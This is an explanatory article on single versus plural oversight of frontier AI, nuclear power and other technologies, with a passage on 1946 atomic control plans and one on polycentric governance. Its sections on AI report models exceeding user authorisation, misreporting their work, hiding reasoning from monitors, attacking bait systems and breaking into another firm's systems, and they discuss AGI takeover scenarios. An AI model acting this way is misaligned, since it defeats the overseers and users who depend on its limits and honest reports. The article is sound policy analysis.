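# Plural and competing oversight of powerful technologies

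## What can be single and what can be plural

Overseeing a technology means setting safety requirements for the firms that build or run it, checking whether they meet them, and stepping in when they don't. Any body that does part of this work, public or private, is an overseer. Countries have divided the work in very different ways. In the United States, one agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a new medicine may go on sale, while three federal agencies and the states' banking departments share the supervision of banks. A single authority is a body that has the final say over a technology and no rival able to check or replace it. The FDA comes close to being one, though Congress and the courts can overrule it. American banking has no such body. Lawmakers face the same choice between one overseer and several in nuclear power and pollution control, and now also for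 the most capable AI systems.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Tests had shown that the model could go beyond what a user had authorised and could fail to report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. OpenAI also saw what it considered high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). As far as the public accounts show, the people who set that bar, measured the model against it and called off the launch all worked for OpenAI.

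Four weeks earlier, the company had gone through the same steps with GPT-6 Astra and reached the opposite conclusion. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development, strengthened its safeguards, and then judged them sufficient for release. To support this judgment, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual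 safeguards, went after those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, defines Critical. Under those rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. This arrangement doesn't make the figures wrong, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it on its own model and judged the results, and no American law required an outsider to agree with them.

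But companies don't always get to decide. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, to suspend all foreign access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users had got past their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline entirely for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Within four months, a government department had pulled two models from the market, and a company had approved one of its own models and shelved another.

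### Four roles

Discussions of who should control a technology often run together four jobs that different people can do.

Developers build the technology and put it into use. In nuclear power or banking, the equivalent is the firm that runs the reactor or the bank. Rule-makers decide what counts as safe enough and what duties a developer has. Verifiers check whether a particular developer or product meets the rules. Analysts produce evidence that everyone else uses, such as test results, accident studies and risk estimates, but have no power of their own to approve or forbid anything. Rule-makers and verifiers are overseers, while analysts are overseers only if a law or contract makes their findings binding.

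Making rules and checking compliance can easily be separate jobs, though agencies such as the FDA do both. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal science, defence and health agencies write a common scale of AI hazards, modelled on the existing categories for nuclear facilities and biosafety levels for laboratories. Separate examiners would then work inside the companies, much as federal examiners do at large banks and nuclear plants.

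The line between verifiers and analysts is harder to see. A verifier checks whether a firm has met a rule, while an analyst studies what the product can do and how to find that out, and may conclude that the rule measures the wrong thing. France used to keep these jobs in separate bodies for nuclear power. A safety authority made the decisions, and a public institute of experts did much of the technical assessment behind them. In January 2025 the French state merged the two into one authority, ASNR. In AI, the analysts' work is still immature, and a verifier who relies on a bad test can unknowingly pass models that should fail. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview of American plans for outside assessment, that it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure.

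One body can hold any of these roles, or many can, and the answer for one role doesn't settle the others.

| Field | Developers or operators | Rule-makers | Verifiers | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, France | One: EDF runs every power reactor | The national government and ASNR | One: ASNR | Mostly ASNR, since the merger of 2025 |
| Medicines, United States | Many drug companies | One: the FDA, under laws passed by Congress | One: the FDA | Many: companies, hospitals and universities run trials |
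| Banking, United States | Thousands of banks | Several federal agencies and the states | Several federal agencies and the states | Many: agency economists, rating firms, academics |
| Frontier AI, United States | A handful of companies | The companies themselves, several states, the White House | Mostly the companies themselves | Several: companies, government testers, private evaluators |

"Competition" can therefore mean two unrelated things, competition among companies and competition among their overseers. American drug companies compete hard with one another, but none of them can take an application to a rival of the FDA. An American bank can change its main supervisor by swapping a national charter for a state one, so its supervisors are to some extent competing for it. French nuclear power has neither kind of competition, since one company runs the reactors and one authority inspects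 them. Wanting several AI companies in the market does not commit someone to a view on how many overseers those companies should have.

Keeping the roles apart also makes the companies' positions easier to follow. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) compared them in August in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. OpenAI wanted Congress to pass one national standard that would replace the states' laws. Anthropic wanted mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong. These two disagreed about how many rule-makers there should be. Google's proposal was about verifiers. It suggested that an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, check voluntary safety audits. OpenAI has since qualified its position slightly. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to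 act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, promised continued support for state legislation until Congress acts.

### Capture, the information gap, spillover and systemic risk

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The US Minerals Management Service is an obvious example. It regulated safety on offshore oil rigs and handled the government's income from oil. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff on the income side had accepted gifts and entertainment from the oil companies they dealt with. More often capture happens without gifts, through a shared outlook, the prospect of a job in the industry, or rules that the largest firms helped to write.

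That last route is already a concern in AI. The White House keeps its framework for reviewing new models secret. Large companies have read it, but developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. This access would become capture if officials shaped the rules to favour the firms that saw them early, and outsiders can't easily check for that while the text stays secret. Private overseers could be captured too. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, called for independent oversight of release decisions, but also wondered how to use outside evaluators without the companies capturing regulation for their own benefit.

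The information gap, which economists call information asymmetry, is the difference between what a firm and its regulator know about the firm's product. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites insiders who say both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. A regulator who examines only products on the market is therefore examining the wrong models, or at least old ones. Models can be dangerous before release, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

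AI developers may not fully know their own product either. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a cover story to the people monitoring them. GPT-6.1 Astra's unreliable accounts of its own work look like a milder version of the same problem. Overseers can also withhold information. The US government uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones need special attention, so the public cannot see where the threshold lies.

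A spillover is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that caused it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face had no part in the test but still had to deal with the break-in. An example of a beneficial spillover came while OpenAI was testing Astra. The model found two unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and OpenAI began reporting them to V8's maintainers. Once the maintainers fix the flaws, all Chrome users will be safer, including those who have never paid OpenAI.

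Systemic risk is the risk that many parts of a system fail together or cause one another to fail. The usual example is banks that hold the same kind of asset. If one has to sell in a hurry, the price falls, the others look weaker, and they have to sell too. Each bank may have seemed sound to an examiner who looked at it alone. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that AI agents pose a similar problem. In his group's research, testing each agent by itself did not always predict how agents would behave together, and the size of the group could change the outcome. The research shows that this effect exists, but not how often it would cause harm among agents in real use.

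European AI law uses "systemic risk" differently from finance, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Companies follow the European usage in documents such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. A single model that helps one person build a weapon is a systemic risk in this legal sense, though bankers would call it a severe spillover.

### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

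The oldest layer is the companies' own frameworks, in which each frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) sets its own danger thresholds and safeguards. These frameworks have had real effects, including on two decisions that Anthropic made itself. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that it gave the model only to a limited set of partners, for defensive security work, because of the model's large jump in capability. Less than three months later it released a public model of the same class with added safeguards, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

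California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes for frontier developers, which the law firm Cooley has compared. All three require developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The Illinois law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Those large developers will have to send the state summaries, every three months by default, of the risks from models they use internally, which is a direct attempt to narrow the information gap. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it puts lives in imminent danger. Illinois will also require yearly outside audits from January 2028. California has passed two laws on who may carry out such work, which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing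 laws* (2026) describes.

The formal federal arrangement is voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It invites developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order expressly states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it.

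It is unclear how voluntary the framework is in practice. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners, and officials approved those partners one by one, 高 reported. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the same journalist that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and as of August no single department or official was in charge of it. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would give the federal government explicit power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, which is known as pre-emption.

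Government test institutes and private evaluators make up the rest. The British government's AI Security Institute tests leading models and publishes some of its findings. METR, an American non-profit, measures how long and complex a task an AI agent can finish without help. Both are analysts and cannot forbid a release.

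## The case for and against a single authority

Frontier AI in the United States has many overseers, and none has the final say. Some people see this as the system's main weakness and want one national or international body to take charge, while others see it as a safeguard. Both sides use "single authority" loosely, often to mean one of three other things.

A lead agency coordinates other bodies, but they keep their own powers. When several American agencies must approve a dam, one leads the study of its environmental effects, and each still decides for itself whether to approve the dam. A monopoly developer is the only organisation that builds or runs a technology, as EDF is for French nuclear power, but it can still answer to one overseer or several. A world government would rule on every subject everywhere, whereas a single authority may cover one technology in one country. The philosopher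 Nick Bostrom calls a world order a singleton if it has one decision-making agency at the top that can fend off any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define centralisation as the degree to which a single institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. World trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental protection, with its hundreds of treaties, is much less so.

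### The two arguments

The argument against a single authority has four premises:

1. Every authority makes mistakes.
2. Its mistakes last longer when nobody can contradict or replace it.
3. Control of a powerful technology is itself a dangerous power.
4. Rivals reduce both dangers, because they can expose mistakes and resist abuse.

The conclusion that a powerful technology should answer to several authorities follows only if we also assume that rival authorities won't create worse dangers than the two they might reduce. People who favour a single authority mostly attack that assumption.

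Critics of plural oversight point out that rival developers may race each other and neglect safety to stay ahead. Rival overseers may leave gaps, because each assumes that another is dealing with a danger. A company that can choose its overseer may pick the one most likely to approve, a practice called forum shopping. The critics' most serious objection concerns technologies that could let one careless or malicious actor harm everybody.

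Bostrom developed that objection in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been harmless or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If setting off a nuclear explosion took only metal, glass and a battery, somebody among billions of people would do it.

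Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation first leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve problems that need every state to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that somebody would use a destructive technology if they could. Leaving this condition would take extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He also accepts that even if it is, it doesn't settle whether to create these powers, because they could support a tyranny.

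Whether additional overseers make things safer depends on how their decisions combine. If a developer needs the consent of three overseers, adding a fourth can only make release harder, though it may also keep a useful product off the market. If any one overseer's consent is enough, a fourth gives the developer another chance, and the most lenient overseer in effect sets the standard. Bostrom's bomb-maker needs nobody's consent, so adding overseers would not help unless at least one could reach everybody. Advocates of several overseers for AI therefore have to specify which actions need every overseer's approval, while those who favor a single overseer have to show that it could reach everyone who matters.

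### Mistakes, and who can correct them

The best reply to the objection that a single authority will make mistakes is that it might make fewer than several would. Machine-learning experts are scarce, and Cihon and colleagues note that separate bodies must each hire their own. Poorer countries and campaign groups also struggle to send people to every meeting. Environmental lawyers use the term "treaty congestion" for this problem, in which each agreement has its own secretariat, reporting duties and travel costs. One well-staffed institution could know more than several thinly staffed ones, and hear from more of the people its decisions affect.

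When a central institution fails, it does more damage because so many issues depend on it. It may also be hard to change. In the 1990s, for example, the International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming who took part in it and how it made rules. A central body that fails at its job but survives can be worse than none, because governments are reluctant to build a second one beside it.

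Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) complicate the claim that rivals shorten mistakes. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments encouraged the use of HFCs to replace chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. HFCs are also potent greenhouse gases, and in 1997 the Kyoto Protocol listed them among the emissions to cut. Many of the same governments were now promoting HFCs under one treaty and restricting them under another. They did not agree to phase HFCs down under the Montreal Protocol until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Many people could contradict the ozone negotiators during that time, but nobody could overrule them. Cihon and colleagues count the episode in favour of centralisation. It also means that the premise about lasting mistakes needs a condition, because criticism shortens an authority's mistakes only if somebody has the power to act on it.

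Central institutions are also slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. Much of this delay comes from the number of governments that have to agree. A small central body might avoid it but would cover fewer countries, and a large one tends to have weaker rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement included few binding duties so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The countries with the most advanced AI have the strongest reasons to resist strict rules, so negotiators of an AI treaty would also have to choose between wide membership and strong rules.

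The record on capture does not clearly support either side. A single institution gives lobbyists one target, and critics accused the World Health Organization of yielding to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. Having several institutions favours whoever can afford to send people to all of them, usually the richest companies and states.

Forum shopping has had good results as well as bad ones. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to a specialist UN agency, and then to the WTO, over the protests of poorer countries. But campaigners against landmines, frustrated by slow UN talks on conventional weapons, joined sympathetic governments in negotiating a ban elsewhere, the Ottawa Treaty. A strict single authority would have prevented both moves. According to Cihon and colleagues, the United States has led most of the successful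 moves, so the freedom to change forums benefits those who are already powerful the most.

Separate institutions sometimes coordinate without anyone in charge. Over decades, many regional and sectoral trade treaties came together in the WTO. The WTO then became so powerful that environmental negotiators began avoiding trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Cihon and colleagues list this influence as an advantage of centralisation. Someone worried about concentrated power could cite it as a disadvantage, since nobody had given trade officials the job of shaping environmental policy.

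They find that political power, lower costs and easier participation favour centralisation, while slowness, brittleness and the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules count against it. Forum shopping and policy coordination could count for or against it, depending on the design. They conclude that a well-designed body with a coherent set of tasks could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". In 2020 they recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradicted one another, worked together and filled gaps before deciding. Their examples show that each of these effects can happen, but not how often. Most concern governments bargaining over treaties, which is different from an agency supervising a company.

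Proposals to keep a central body from becoming rigid include periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, which end an institution's powers on a set date unless its members renew them. These are sensible ways to address lasting mistakes, but accepting them means giving up part of the case for a single authority. An authority that its members can readily let expire can be replaced, so it is no longer a single authority in the strict sense.

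### Power over the technology itself

An overseer that can only forbid things can keep a useful product off the market or favour one company over another, but it can't use the technology, whereas an authority that also builds and owns the technology can. The premise that control is dangerous therefore applies much more strongly to a single authority that is also the monopoly developer.

Part of the objection to a single authority applies even if the people in charge behave well. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people who live at someone else's mercy are unfree, even when that person treats them kindly. In practice, people usually behave decently partly because they depend on others who can object or refuse to cooperate. The leaders of an organisation that needs nobody's cooperation would not face that pressure, and the organisation would attract people who want to escape it.

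Some American proposals would combine the two roles by putting the government in charge of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares such a project with several competing ones on racing, power and information security.

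A single project would end the race among Western companies, though the gain might be modest. Regulation could slow that race anyway, and competition gives companies reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead, leaving more time to slow down later, when the systems become most dangerous. But China might centralise too, or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A large official project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause.

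Hadshar and Davidson expect a clearer effect on power. A single project would have no competitors, so fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose misconduct. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker tools. It would also work more closely with the government, since there is only one president to deal with. This would make it easier for a small group to seize power. It would also be easier to give an AI secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to serve particular people, without anyone noticing.

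A single project could strengthen or weaken information security. It would have fewer separate systems to defend and more help from the state. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

Forethought leans against centralising because it risks concentrating power, but calls the question very uncertain. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One of their suggestions is to keep several developers but require a central body's approval for one especially dangerous step, training a much more capable model.

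Their conclusion depends heavily on two judgments. One is that the government could regulate several private projects well enough. This gained some support in June 2026, when the Commerce Department got two Anthropic models taken offline without owning the company. But withdrawing a publicly available product is easier than controlling a race between models that companies keep private. The other judgment is that there is a less than 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. A reader who thinks the chance is much higher could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a single project, if it would in fact go more slowly.

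If a government took over AGI development, most of the checks on it would have to be designed into the project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes what those checks might look like, without taking a position on whether a takeover would be wise. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over the project. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it access to new systems, staff would have to present evidence that the step was safe and get approval from a supermajority of the board. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, as workers at Toyota can stop a production line, but extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people. Employees could also challenge safety decisions before an internal panel modelled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

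One advantage of a single project is that it could set one list of dangers that require a pause, without fearing that a less careful American competitor would carry on. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead. But a national monopoly would still face pressure from competitors abroad. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that if safety tests were inconclusive, fear of an adversary could tempt the project to take the risk.

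These checks would help a project notice its mistakes, but they would do less to stop its leaders, or the government above them, from abusing the project's power. An internal board is easier to get rid of than a competing company. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a very powerful project would keep obeying its own checks and balances, because its leaders could change or ignore them.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes the extreme case of the concern about power. Whoever builds the first AGI decides whose instructions it follows. If that AI could then rapidly produce far more capable successors, its developer might be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from catching up. The developer would then have become a world government without anyone having decided to create one. How likely this is depends on how fast the AI improves,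 how long the improvement lasts and how little it relies on outsiders, and nobody knows any of these. A private company is less likely than a state to reach that position, because its own government could take it over first.

In the note, Forethought argues that taking this possibility seriously makes it more attractive for a group of democratic governments to run the first project together. They would work under a temporary agreement with a fixed date for renegotiation, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain control by increasing its population. Countries outside the group would receive large benefits and credible promises that the project would respect their sovereignty, since fear of domination might otherwise drive them to sabotage or attack it. Forethought does not claim that this would be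 the best plan once everything else is considered. The plan also borrows from the argument for rivals, because it relies on member governments to restrain one another.

### The atomic plans of 1946

Governments have negotiated seriously over a single world authority for a dangerous technology before. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

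The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons enforced only by inspectors offered no prospect of security. Reactors for power and for bombs need the same mines and much of the same equipment, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended to do with its plants. A single uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors. The job would be too dreary to attract good scientists, and inspectors who did no research of their own would not recognise a new method of making bomb material. They thought the controlling body had to be at least as inventive as anyone trying to evade it.

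The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run the plants that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. This would make cheating much easier to detect, because anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they said the uranium was for.

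The strongest reply to the idea that an overseer should only be allowed to forbid is that an overseer outside the technology may not know enough to control it, and may have to build the dangerous thing itself to learn enough. Doing so would create the concentration of power that opponents of a single authority fear. Congress later gave the US Atomic Energy Commission a similar mix of duties, making it both promote and police civilian reactors.

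The consultants tried to limit this danger. They wanted countries and companies to carry on with medical uses, most research and the less dangerous kinds of power reactor, under licence where necessary. They also proposed spreading the authority's plants and stockpiles among many countries. They did not expect the authority to be able to defend a plant against the country where it stood. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the plan's last line of defence was that rival nations would have similar plants on theirs.

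It also contained a mistake of the kind that the first two premises describe. To allow power reactors in national hands, Barnard and colleagues counted on "denaturing" the fuel, which meant treating uranium or plutonium to make it very hard to use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that experts at the time believed denaturing would work, but that it was not technically possible. Some of the best-informed people in the world had relied on it to draw part of the line between safe and dangerous work. The consultants insisted that the authority keep re-examining that line, but only the authority would have been allowed to study explosives, so outsiders would have had little chance of finding the error.

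Bernard Baruch, a financier and the American delegate, presented a revised plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946, that kept the authority but made punishment central. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto Security Council action. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946) he insisted, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He reasoned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a very different proposal.

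| | Consultants' report | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | The international authority | The international authority | National governments |
| Who punishes violations | Left for negotiation | The United Nations, with no veto | National law and the Security Council, with the veto |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a stage to be decided later | Once the control system works | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

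Gromyko told a committee in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The two sides also disagreed about which steps should come first. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans had given up anything comparable. The United States could have learned where Soviet uranium was and then withdrawn from the plan.

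The UN commission adopted Baruch's principles on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that Gromyko accepted majority votes for inspectors' everyday decisions. He objected to losing the veto over punishment. Ten of the twelve members had sided with the United States, so the Soviet government had reason to expect that a world authority without a veto would usually do the same. An international authority can therefore look like a foreign power to the states it outvotes.

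Removing that disagreement would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make it fail. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to strike the Soviet programme. The veto may have been worth little, since the only real penalty for a great power was war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

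Governments later settled for a system closer to the one the consultants had rejected, in which countries run their own nuclear programmes and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects most of them. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. That record counts against the view that only a single authority could prevent disaster, although several close calls suggest that luck played a part. Governments never created the authority proposed in 1946, so we don't know how well it would have worked.

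The consultants also had a physical advantage that they would not have against Bostrom's bomb-maker. Making atomic energy required uranium, which is found in useful quantities in relatively few places. They wrote that protection would have been vastly more difficult if clay or iron had been enough. AI has no exact equivalent to uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out, among other differences, that private companies lead AI development, that the field is easier to enter and that violations are harder to verify. The closest equivalent is advanced computing power, whose supply Cihon and colleagues describe as highly concentrated. A body that controlled this supply could decide who trains the largest models. It would have much less control over finished open-weight models, because people can copy them and run them on far less hardware than training required.

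## Polycentric governance

In polycentric governance, several decision-making bodies, each with real independence, act under some shared rules. Its supporters hope that these bodies will correct one another's mistakes without creating the gaps and contradictions that critics of plural oversight fear. Most of the evidence comes from police departments, irrigation canals and fisheries, so that evidence's relevance to AI depends on how closely governing frontier models resembles governing any of these.

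### From science to city government

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, wrote about polycentric order in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951), where he argued against state planning of research. He later explained the idea with a jigsaw puzzle. Suppose several people have to finish a huge puzzle quickly. If each works alone on a share of the pieces, they will get almost nowhere, and if a leader directs every move, the group can go no faster than the leader can think. They do best working on the same puzzle in sight of one another, because each piece that fits shows everyone what to try next. Polanyi thought scientists do this when they respond to one another's published results. Nobody directs them, but they share standards of evidence, and journals reject work that falls short of those standards.

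Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, applied the word "polycentric" to cities too. Counties, towns and special districts divided up the typical American metropolis. Reformers called this a "crazy-quilt pattern" and wanted to merge them into one large government, nicknamed "Gargantua". Ostrom and colleagues replied that the right size for a government depends on the service it provides. A harbour may need an authority for the whole region, while a neighbourhood park does not. A town can also decide what its residents need and pay someone else to provide it. Lakewood, near Los Angeles, became a city in 1954 and bought its policing from the county.

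A decade later, Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* restated their definition of a polycentric political system as one with many centres of decision that are formally independent of one another. The three scholars considered it a question of fact whether such centres work together as a system. The answer depends on whether the centres take one another into account by competing, signing contracts, cooperating or taking their disputes to a court.

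Several other arrangements resemble polycentric governance. Under decentralisation, a central government hands tasks to local offices and can take them back. French prefects run the state's business in each department, but the national government appoints and removes them, so they are not independent centres of authority. Federalism gives states powers of their own, usually through a constitution. A federation can be polycentric, but a polycentric system may also include courts, professional bodies and private companies whose territories overlap. In a fragmented system, the centres have no good way to reconcile their decisions. For years, for example, the ozone treaty encouraged HFCs while the climate treaty restricted them. Polycentric systems still have rules. American banks have several supervisors, but statutes settle who may close a failing bank and who pays its depositors.

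American oversight of frontier AI is only partly polycentric by this standard. Three states, several federal bodies and the companies make decisions, but the White House keeps its review framework secret, so state officials and outside testers cannot adjust to it.

### The police studies

The reformers' theory predicted that large police departments would serve people better and more cheaply than small ones. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University and Vincent's wife, began testing this prediction with colleagues in 1970.

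In Indianapolis, researchers compared three small independent communities that had their own police with three nearby neighbourhoods served by the city's much larger department, matched so that department size would be the main difference. Residents served by the small departments were less often victims of crime and more likely to report crimes. They also said the police came faster, and they rated their police more highly. In the Chicago area, the researchers compared two poor, mostly Black villages with similar neighbourhoods inside the city. Chicago spent about 14 times as much on policing its neighbourhoods, yet residents of the villages reported service that was about as good.

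The group went on to study other cities, including St. Louis, and then mapped police services in 80 metropolitan areas. Two departments rarely patrolled the same streets, so there was less duplication than critics supposed. In areas with many departments, the most efficient ones got more done with the same resources than the most efficient departments elsewhere. But radio communications and crime laboratories did better in areas with only a few providers.

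These studies are good evidence against the claim that merging departments always improves policing, but weaker evidence that small departments cause better policing. People choose where to live, and matching on housing and income can't remove every difference between a suburb and a city district. Some of the measures were residents' opinions. The early comparisons covered few places and looked at everyday work such as answering calls. Small departments could do this work well partly because they didn't have to run their own crime laboratories.

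They also provide little information about abuse. Ferguson, Missouri, is a small city in the St. Louis area with its own police department. In 2015 the US Justice Department found that city officials had pressed the police to raise money through tickets, and that officers routinely violated residents' constitutional rights. In that year's budget, the city expected fines and fees to provide almost a quarter of its general revenue. Dozens of other small departments surrounded Ferguson's, but none of them could stop these practices. The federal government sued, and in 2016 the city agreed to reforms under a court's supervision.

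In AI oversight, checking how a hospital uses a diagnostic tool is somewhat like patrol work, since it depends on local knowledge and many bodies could do it. Testing whether a frontier model can help someone build a biological weapon is more like running a crime laboratory, since it takes rare expertise, secure facilities and a lot of computing power. The police studies therefore suggest many overseers for the first job and only a few for the second.

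### Long-lived commons

Elinor Ostrom's later work concerned commons, such as fishing grounds, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is gone for the others. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people sharing a commons would ruin it, which led many readers to conclude that only a government or a private owner could save it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom examined shared resources that had lasted for generations, including Swiss mountain pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish and Philippine irrigation systems, and compared them with others that had failed. The survivors' rules differed greatly, but she found eight design principles behind them:

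1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help change them.
4. The people who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with serious or repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
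7. The government respects the users' right to organise.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, users organise in layers, with small groups nested inside bigger ones.

Elinor Ostrom drew up this list of principles after looking at which cases had succeeded, so it might have fitted her cases better than others. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found the principles well supported, though they proposed splitting several in two. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), cited large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world, which cast doubt on the assumption that governments always manage such resources better than the people who use them.

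Ostrom also reported that communication alone reduces overuse, contrary to the predictions of game theory. In experiments she published with Roy Gardner and James Walker in 1992, groups of eight students drew on a shared fund that paid everyone less if the group took too much. When the students couldn't talk, they earned 21% of the possible return. One conversation raised this to 55%, and repeated conversations to 73%, although nobody could enforce a promise.

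### Do the findings carry over?

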